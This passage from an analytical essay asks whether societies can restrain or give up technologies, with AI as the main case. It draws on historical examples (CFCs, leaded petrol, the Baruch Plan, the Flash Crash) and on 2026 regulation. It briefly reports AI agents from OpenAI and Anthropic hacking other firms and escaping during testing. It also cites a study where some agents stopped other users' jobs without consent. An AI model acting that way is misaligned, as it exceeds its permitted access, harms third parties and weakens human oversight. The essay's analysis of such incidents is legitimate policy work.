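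The US Navy had different priorities. Admiral Hyman Rickover wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and light water suited that. Hughes said in his interview that Rickover had to create his own organisation because the Navy's existing ones couldn't adapt to something as radical as a nuclear submarine. Rickover's success helped light-water reactors gain momentum. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly for Cold War prestige, the naval design was closest to ready. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

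In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, in effect subsidizing the early buyers. Subsidies also helped American designs into Europe, and each plant gave the builders experience that made the next one look like a safer purchase. France gave up its own gas-graphite design for light water in 1969.

Cowan argues that light water may well not have been the best choice. Some engineers thought that gas-cooled designs would have been cheaper or safer with as much development, but those designs never received it, so nobody can check. Canada's heavy-water reactors have generally worked well, but Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors took years longer to build than planned, and Britain later built a light-water plant. A defender of light water could say that it won on merit, while Cowan's supporters could answer that Britain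 built too few gas-cooled reactors to learn how to build them well.

The order of events is much less disputed, and it fits Arthur's model. But governments and two large companies made most of the important decisions, and Canada stayed out because its government was willing to support a different design. The case therefore illustrates Collingridge's dilemma better than Winner's drift. In 1953, a few officials could have kept several designs going, but they didn't know which one they would want twenty years later.

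### Mature systems that people rebuilt or abandoned

Hughes described how large systems develop until they have momentum and a settled style. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) find that after this point, operators rebuild the systems, rivals fight over them, and some systems shrink until others replace them.

By the First World War, nearly all American towns of more than 10,000 people had an electric streetcar. From about 1914, informal taxis called jitneys took as many as half of some streetcar companies' passengers. The companies used the law to put most jitneys out of business, but jitney passengers were getting used to motor vehicles and soon bought cars. In France, the railways' share of overland freight fell from above 70 per cent in the 1920s to below 40 per cent by the 1970s, while the roads' share rose from about 10 per cent to more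 than half. British coal had been declining since the 1930s. It suffered from the deadly London smog of 1952, clean-air laws, cheap oil, a hostile government and then competition from gas. Output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015. Some of this was deliberate policy, and planned phase-outs should be considered separately.

A long-established operator can also lose control of its market while its equipment still works. South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, had a near-monopoly when independent producers began to challenge it in 2008. A government programme then bought more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from 77 independent projects, and the prices bid for wind and solar power fell by more than half in three years. Eskom responded by delaying contracts. When Sovacool and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether Eskom would adapt or decline.

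These cases are evidence against a strong view of momentum, such as the one in *Momentum*, an undated essay on Hughes's theory. *Momentum* defines path dependence as leaving no way back to rejected alternatives, and says that even political authorities have trouble steering large systems. But its example of momentum is the American car, which led to remote suburbs and helped to destroy public transport. Sovacool and colleagues describe the same history as the decline of streetcars. They chose their cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases can't show how often decline happens or how long it usually takes.

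Cases in which one widely used technology replaced another are less reassuring about human control than they first seem. French freight moved from rail to road, and British electricity generation moved from coal to gas and nuclear power. In each case, one large system replaced another, and people remained just as dependent on transport or electricity. Similarly, a dominant AI company could collapse and a competitor's software could take over the decisions it had been making, without returning any of them to human caseworkers.

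Dependence can also change how the operators of a healthy system treat their customers. Sovacool and colleagues describe British utilities that expanded, then found it profitable to get rid of poor customers through high deposits, prepayment meters and disconnection. Operators can also press customers who depend on an enlarged system to change their habits in ways that raise profits. These customers can still complain, but they have fewer alternatives than when the system was new.

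### Changing the model or giving up AI

Some features of AI make it much easier to change than a reactor. Models from different developers accept instructions in plain language, and a company can often replace one with another by altering a few lines of code. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run the models on their own computers and the developer can't take them away. AI can also help a company switch by converting files, rewriting software or drafting a manual for the work. And an office's assistant doesn't necessarily get much better when other offices use it too. In Arthur's terms, the benefit from other users may be small, which makes it less likely that one model will dominate permanently.

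Other features make an AI model harder to replace. An organisation builds up instructions, tests, records and connections to its own databases, and learns where a particular model tends to go wrong. A replacement will make different mistakes, which someone has to find, and in medicine or welfare benefits it may also need fresh approval. If companies' AI agents come to negotiate with one another in a format that one developer controls, the benefit of using the same developer's models as other companies could become large. People also get attached to particular models, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

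The investment around AI looks more like Hughes's power systems. Data centres cost a great deal and need long-term supplies of electricity, and many people now have careers and savings that depend on their use, though not necessarily on which model wins. Jedlička thinks expectations could feed a backlash, but they may also add to the pressure to adopt AI, since a manager who believes that every competitor will adopt it has a reason to do so first.

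Switching from one AI model to another is a different problem from giving up AI. In many countries, a household can change its electricity supplier in a few minutes, but it can't practically give up electricity. Interchangeable models make switching easy, but they may make giving up AI harder, because an office that can replace its AI vendor in an afternoon sees less need to keep caseworkers in reserve.

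Being able to change vendors still gives the manager real control, provided the models differ in the way she cares about. But without caseworkers, she couldn't check a new vendor's software any better than the old one's.

Researchers would need to measure, over several years, both how hard it is to switch to another model and how hard it is to do the work without AI. On Hughes's account, working without AI will get harder as skills, money and rules build up around the technology, even if switching models keeps getting easier. Past attempts to withdraw AI systems provide some evidence, but most organisations won't voluntarily try this across their whole operation.

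Near the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner suggested a smaller step he called Luddism as epistemology. People would disconnect a technology for a while, without destroying it, to find out what had come to depend on it. A benefits office could do this for one week a year, with staff deciding a sample of claims without AI and recording the delays and mistakes. If these stayed about the same after five years of heavier use, the case for momentum would be weak, at least in that office. If they increased every year while changing vendors got cheaper, the manager would be increasingly free to choose between AI systems but less able to stop using AI altogether.

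## When have societies restrained or replaced a technology?

Streetcars and British coal declined largely because customers found something cheaper or more convenient. People have also deliberately given up technologies that still worked and made money, because they caused harm. Taking decisions back from AI would be more like this deliberate kind of change. Four such efforts largely succeeded, though one took most of a century and others were seriously breached. A fifth, the most ambitious, failed within a year.

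### The ozone layer

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1928 as a safer coolant for refrigerators. The gases don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Factories were then making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common CFCs.

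The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which was easy because pumps and other propellants worked nearly as well. Interest then faded, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, let most of its research on substitutes lapse in the early 1980s. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. The following year, DuPont accepted the case for international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

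Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined, just as a technology in Arthur's model becomes more attractive as more people use it. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

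Anyone with the right instruments can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases by sampling the air. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The Antarctic ozone layer should recover by about 2066. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the protocol's members agreed to cut those too.

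People depended on refrigeration, but hardly anyone needed CFCs in particular. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell their replacements.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on CFCs, had already found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales while a government panel investigated. The panel found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further study, and the industry paid for most of that research for the next forty years.

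By the early 1970s nearly all American petrol contained lead. Carmakers designed engines for it, and refineries used it because it was the cheapest way to raise octane, a measure of a fuel's resistance to knocking. Efforts to reduce smog first broke this dependence. To meet new limits on exhaust fumes, carmakers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and lead ruins converters. Filling stations therefore had to sell unleaded petrol alongside leaded, and fewer drivers needed lead as new cars replaced old ones.

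Researchers then found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent, and let those who cut faster sell credits to those who needed more time. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

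Leaded petrol lasted longer elsewhere. When the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it in 2002, 117 countries still used it. Innospec, one of the last makers of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria's filling stations stopped selling leaded petrol in July 2021, 98 years after its first sale anywhere, although many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

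This case is the best evidence that people can undo deep dependence on a technology, but it also shows that doing so can take a long time. The replacement was unusually convenient because it went through the same pumps into similar cars, and drivers did not have to learn new skills.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. Germs are unreliable weapons that can spread to the side that uses them. The United States also had nuclear weapons and had reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological weapons, and nearly 190 have joined.

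The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it, then expanded its own programme behind an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but in 1994 scientists showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The West learned much more about the programme when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

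Governments then spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. The objection had some force, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

It is hard to tell how well the treaty banning biological weapons has worked. No government now admits to having them, and armies have hardly used them since 1945. The treaty probably helps by making the weapons shameful. But the largest biological weapons programme in history ran for nearly two decades under the ban, and it came to light mainly through an accident and a defector.

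### Inherited changes to human genes

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting person, and their children can inherit the changes. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such editing much easier after 2012. Many countries had already banned it, some under a European convention of 1997. In December 2015, scientists at an international meeting declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. That month, the US Congress barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications to attempt such a pregnancy.

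Nevertheless, in November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that his team had edited embryos to resist HIV and that a woman had given birth to twin girls. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had warned the public. The news came out when a journalist found the trial in a public register, shortly before He posted videos about it.

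Other scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. No one has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. A single breach, which he publicized himself, is a fairly good record for a method that many laboratories could use.

However, few people needed embryo editing, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead. No hospital or industry would have to change anything to comply. The restraint will face a harder test if the method becomes safe and people want to pay for it. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research towards making it safe.

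### The plan to control the atom

The Baruch Plan was an attempt to restrain nuclear technology before it spread. It was based on a March 1946 proposal by an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which called for an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee reasoned that inspectors alone could never keep up with national programmes. If mining uranium were illegal for everyone but the authority, a country caught doing it would have no innocent explanation.

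Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working, which left the Soviet Union to take the first risk. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, which put the first risk on the United States. The bomb would be banned and all stocks destroyed before any system of control was in place.

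On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Many conditions looked favourable for international control. Only the United States had the bomb, it had about nine, and everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima. But nothing else gave a country comparable military power, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and he would not accept foreign inspectors throughout the Soviet Union. Some historians think no plan could have worked, while others blame Baruch's terms.

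Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of a 1968 treaty that most other countries joined and that inspectors help to enforce.

### Comparing the conditions with AI

| Case and result | Dependence at the time | Substitute | Producers | Visibility of harm | Could outsiders check? |
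|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987: almost eliminated | Wide but shallow | Some ready, others a few years away | A few chemical companies | High after 1985 | Yes, by sampling air |
| Leaded petrol, 1970s: eliminated from cars by 2021 | Deep | Yes, in the same pumps | A few additive makers, many refiners | Low until researchers tested blood | Yes, by testing fuel |
| Biological weapons, 1972: banned, with a huge breach | Shallow | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | A few states, though many could start | Mostly a fear about the future | No |
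| Heritable gene editing, 2015: one known breach | None | Usually, embryo screening | Many capable laboratories | Mostly a fear about the future | Poorly |
| Atomic bombs, 1946: the plan failed | Shallow | None | One state, with another close behind | Extreme | Only with inspectors inside each country |
| AI, 2026: undecided | Deep in software, shallower elsewhere | People, at greater cost | A few leading developers, countless users | High for break-ins, low for slow loss of control | Partly for training, hardly for use |

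No single condition decided the outcome in these cases. Atomic weapons had few producers, societies depended on them little, and their harm was terrible and obvious, yet the plan to control them still failed. Having a substitute seems to matter a great deal, but five hand-picked cases can't show how much.

The entry on AI dependence is the most likely to go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor found that programmers took up AI much faster than most other workers, but hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. The benefits office might use its software for only a few minutes per claim and still be unable to manage a week without it. A novelist who uses a chatbot all day could give it up tomorrow. In most offices today, AI may still be about as replaceable as CFCs were in 1987.

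Replacing one AI model with another may be about as easy as changing the gas in a refrigerator, but replacing AI altogether means using people, who cost more. Chemists made the substitutes for CFCs better and cheaper over time. People become a worse substitute for AI over time, because they work at about the same speed while the machines improve. A cheaper compromise would be to keep the software and enough trained staff to take over from it, but the staff would be idle much of the time and tempting to cut.

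Few companies can train the most capable AI models, so they are a natural point of control, as DuPont was for CFCs. Limiting CFC production also limited everyone's use of CFCs, but a rule about how developers train and test their models would not limit how much work people delegate to them. The benefits manager could still hand every claim to AI and let her staff go. Controlling delegation would mean dealing with a very large number of employers and public bodies, so in this respect AI looks more like gene editing than like CFCs.

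Harm from AI is easy to see when agents hack another company. A slow loss of control has no sign as clear as the ozone hole, and its early effects may look like improvements, such as shorter queues. Leaded petrol offers some hope, because people couldn't see that harm either until blood tests revealed it. However, researchers had agreed on what to measure for lead, and they have no agreed measure for a slow loss of control.

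Outsiders can check some things about training. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A hundred thousand chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to do that many. A site of that size uses as much electricity as a small city, so it would be hard to hide. Checking what happens inside the site is harder. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so those tools were probably not ready. Checking whether a caseworker could overrule the software is harder still, because somebody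 would have to visit the office and test her.

### Are the remembered successes the easy ones?

People who think restraint is possible have collected far more than four examples. Matthijs Maas, while working on AI governance at Cambridge, compiled about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned, though he said many needed much more study. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, points out that people at the time often thought these technologies were inevitable. The cases are good evidence against the claim that nobody ever gives up a powerful technology.

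A long list of technologies that societies passed up doesn't show that restraint is common, because some of the cases may not be restraint. For example, petrol cars displaced electric cars in the early twentieth century. If drivers rejected electric cars for cultural reasons, society passed up a promising technology, but if the batteries weren't good enough, it gave up little.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases where someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up over concerns about harm that wouldn't directly affect them. Candidates include geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The four successes look weaker by this test. DuPont agreed to limits when it could hope to sell the replacements, refiners removed lead because the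 law required it, and Nixon gave up weapons that the United States had little need for. The scientists who could have edited embryos but didn't are probably the best example, since the first to do it could have expected at least to become famous.

The cases could also mislead in the other direction. When people hold back early enough, there may be no product, no industry and little for historians to find. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the famous examples suggest.

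A fairer test would list the technologies that people tried to restrain and count how often they succeeded. The list would include fossil fuels. Diplomats agreed a climate treaty in 1992 and added binding limits in 1997, much as they had done for ozone, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. It would also include poison gas, since the European powers promised in 1899 not to use gas shells but were using gas against one another by 1915. The climate comparison is more worrying for AI, because if machines come to do most of the work in an economy, AI will resemble coal and oil far more than it resembles the CFCs once used in spray cans.

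Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, and American regulators took about 50 to get from the first deaths at lead plants to serious limits. Societies could still act after these delays because neither substance had taken over the work of the people who had to replace it.

### Laws, bills and talks in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the Commission can demand documents, access models to evaluate them and order a company to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, wherever the developer is based, according to The Next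 Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

All of this is binding, but the Commission has barely tested it. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms, the Commission's AI Office began questioning the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about how far the law reaches, with some arguing that an exemption for research covers the testing during which the agents got out. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, though formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

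Staffing may limit what the Commission can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare also describes a proposal to postpone the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those rules require human oversight and would apply to a benefits office, since they cover software that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for help. The Commission's new powers apply to the companies that make general-purpose models.

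The United States has no comparable federal law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. California's SB 53, which is in force, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies the law to affect other states and countries.

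Three proposals in Congress go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let the regulator ban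 fully automated AI research. This is the closest any of the three proposals comes to limiting delegation, though it applies only to AI developers' own work.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors include one Republican, and none of the three proposals has become law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months. A delay like that would hardly have mattered in 1987, but AI companies release several generations of models in 18 months, and an office can cut its caseworkers' jobs in one budget.

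American developers also signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump in September. It is voluntary and covers independent audits and protection against systems gaining access they shouldn't have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the six companies involved each agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. A company that missed every date would be embarrassed but wouldn't have broken a law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

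The UN talks on autonomous weapons are directly about delegation, since they concern how far a machine may decide whom to kill. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to draft rules by 2028 but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

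The talks take place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can veto a decision. Baruch, by contrast, had insisted on removing the veto over punishments, and the Soviet Union had refused. Diplomats have not yet agreed on any rules, but they still have some time. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have used drones that choose their own targets, but only in a few places so far.

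### What successful steering would look like

A limit that people obey even when they lose a lot by it would be better evidence that governments can control developers than a signed treaty or a fine. For example, the European Commission might keep a popular model off the European market until its developer fixed a fault, and find that the developer complied and that customers didn't simply switch to a model with the same fault. A signature isn't enough, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it, and neither is a fine that a company pays without changing what it does.

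Withdrawing a popular AI model wouldn't show that societies can stop a passive loss of control, because the model might return safer and every benefits office might then rely on it completely. To prevent that loss, a government would have to require institutions to stay able to work without AI, and send inspectors to check.

Regulators could tell that lead policy was working because blood lead levels fell. A yearly week without AI, of the kind Winner's idea suggests, could give them a similar measure of human control over AI. The three bills in Congress mainly cover developers, so even if one passed and worked as intended, offices could still do worse in that week each year than the year before.

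## Does competition force institutions to hand over more decisions?

The bills in Congress would leave most employers free to decide how many people check their AI's work, but many writers expect competition to force that number down. On this view, an organisation that keeps human review is slower or more expensive than one that drops it, so it loses customers, money or battles until it drops review too or disappears. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on this being true almost everywhere.

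Competition forces a firm to cut human review only if review costs money, customers care more about a lower price or a faster answer than about extra mistakes, and the firm would lose enough by losing those customers to matter. A private bank with loyal clients and large profits could probably pay human reviewers for decades. Some institutions also cut review without any competitors. The invented benefits office dismissed its caseworkers when its budget shrank, even though claimants had no other office to go to.

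### Selection that nobody chose

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more general argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thinks scholars mostly use "determinism" to dismiss one another, and that a reasonable version of the idea is worth keeping. In his version, societies try many tools and ways of organising themselves, and economic and military competition selects among them. Those that make a society richer or stronger spread, because other societies copy them or lose to the ones that have them. This can happen even if nobody wants the result.

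Dafoe also argues that the answer depends on the scale of analysis. In individual cases, people clearly choose their technologies, as Parliament did when it kept London's electricity local. Over centuries and across many rival states, competition leaves them less room to choose.

Japan, for example, could do without better guns only while nobody who had them was threatening it. Japanese armies used guns heavily in the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns then brought a long peace, restricted the making of guns and did little to improve them for more than two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

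Competition doesn't always favour the arrangement with the fewest people. A bank that uses software to approve bad loans faster will go bankrupt sooner. Competition removes human review only where the review costs the firm more than it saves. But many of the mistakes that reviewers catch would hurt someone outside the firm, such as a claimant, and the firm won't account for that harm unless a court or regulator makes it do so.

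### Two firms and a promise

A simple game shows how two firms could both drop human review even though both would rather keep it. Suppose two insurers use AI to assess claims, and each decides every quarter whether to have people check the results. The table gives their quarterly profits in millions.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
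| A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and B is in the same position. If they play only once, both drop it and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

This can change if the firms play repeatedly. Suppose each firm keeps review until it catches the other dropping review, and then drops its own forever. How well this strategy works depends on the discount factor, *d*, which measures how much a firm values next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 now.

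A firm that always keeps review gets 3 every quarter, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A firm that drops it gets 4 once and then 2 every quarter, worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) shows that keeping review is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*, which means *d* must be at least 1/2. Most firms value a payoff next quarter at more than half of the same payoff now, so their *d* is above 1/2.

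If it takes three quarters to detect that a firm has dropped review, the firm gets 4 in each of those quarters before its profit falls to 2. Keeping review is then at least as good as dropping it only when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*³, so *d*³ must be at least 1/2 and *d* at least about 0.79. If detection takes twelve quarters, *d* must be at least about 0.94. A longer delay makes dropping review more attractive because the firm gains 1 in each quarter it goes undetected and loses 1 in each quarter afterwards.

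The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the game ends. If an AI developer thinks there is a one in four chance each round that somebody wins the race, its *d* can't be higher than 0.75. That is enough for cooperation if the developers notice immediately when one of them drops review, but not if they take three rounds to notice.

So cooperation depends heavily on how quickly firms can see one another delegate decisions. Davidson claims that a few dozen leaders could make a deal, but that depends on this speed as well as on their small number. Competitors notice a price cut within a day, but they might take years to notice that a rival's reviewers have stopped reading the files, especially if the reviewers still have their jobs and sign the forms.

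Quick detection makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each insurer expects the other to drop review, each does best by dropping it too, in every quarter. A false alarm would end the arrangement permanently, and more firms would mean more chances for a false alarm.

A regulator could change the payoffs instead. A fine of more than 1 per quarter would make keeping review the better choice whatever the other firm did. But if inspectors caught only one in four offenders each time, the fine would have to be more than 4. Mistakes have the same effect as a fine when the firm has to pay for them itself.

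The game assumes that the firms are better off if both keep review. If the AI were good enough that review mostly wasted money, both firms might instead get 3.5 by dropping it, and they would happily do so together. Competition might still make them drop it sooner, but it wouldn't force them to do anything they wanted to avoid.

### The Flash Crash

Financial trading is the clearest case of competition removing people from individual decisions. A firm whose staff approved every order would be too slow to compete with programs that trade in thousandths of a second. On 6 May 2010, these programs helped cause a crash that lasted only minutes.

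Share prices were already falling that day because of bad economic news from Europe. In the afternoon, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor owned shares and wanted protection in case they fell. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at an American regulator.

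The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The same investor had made a sale of similar size before, using a mixture of human traders and programs that did consider price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

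High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them. This increased the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. The price of the futures fell roughly 3 per cent in about four minutes. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

High-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves like a "hot potato", according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At its lowest, the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Some shares briefly sold for a cent.

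Then the Chicago exchange's safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the market soon recovered most of the loss.

Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business doubted the official account and suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a red herring. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large fake orders that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But in every serious account, the programs followed their owners' instructions.

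Regulators introduced new trading halts within weeks. At first, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average price. They also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to a 7 per cent fall. Whole-market halts took effect four times in March 2020. The halts for individual shares and funds have a more mixed record. Nearly 1,300 of them occurred on one day in August 2015, and they made some funds harder to price.

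These halts work partly because an exchange sees every order immediately and can stop everyone at once, so no firm loses business by being the one that pauses. In the review game, this would be like having almost immediate detection and a referee who could enforce the promise. Few other industries have anything similar. For example, a regulator can't monitor every insurer's claims department in real time.

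The Flash Crash supports the claim that competition can push people out of individual decisions. It doesn't show that they lost control of the market, since they could still stop trading and change the rules. But while people decided when the programs had to stop trading, they took back hardly any of the decisions the programs made between halts.

### When everyone has an agent

AI agents now act for people in less specialised settings, and those people often want the same things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does worse when each person has a separate agent than when one agent serves everyone, using five leading models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

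In one, researchers' agents shared a limited budget for running AI models overnight. In another, programmers' agents competed to get fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. In the last, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one member had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

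Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that dealt with every user, with teams in which each agent served one user. The results below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the team members could message one another.

| Setting | What the score measures | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
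| Shared codebase | Value of the fixes that made the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |
| Group meal or trip | The particular request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | – |

Some gaps were much larger for other models. In the clinic setting with scattered facts, one OpenAI model scored 57 per cent as a team and 93 per cent as a coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in a single call, its gap shrank to four percentage points. Stopping agents from sending messages made team results collapse in two settings, but in the clinic it improved Opus 5's results.

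Most of the agents' failures did not come from ruthless competition. In the budget setting, many agents did nothing at all, especially in large teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on some other companies' models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference.

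In the meal and trip setting, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached its working memory.

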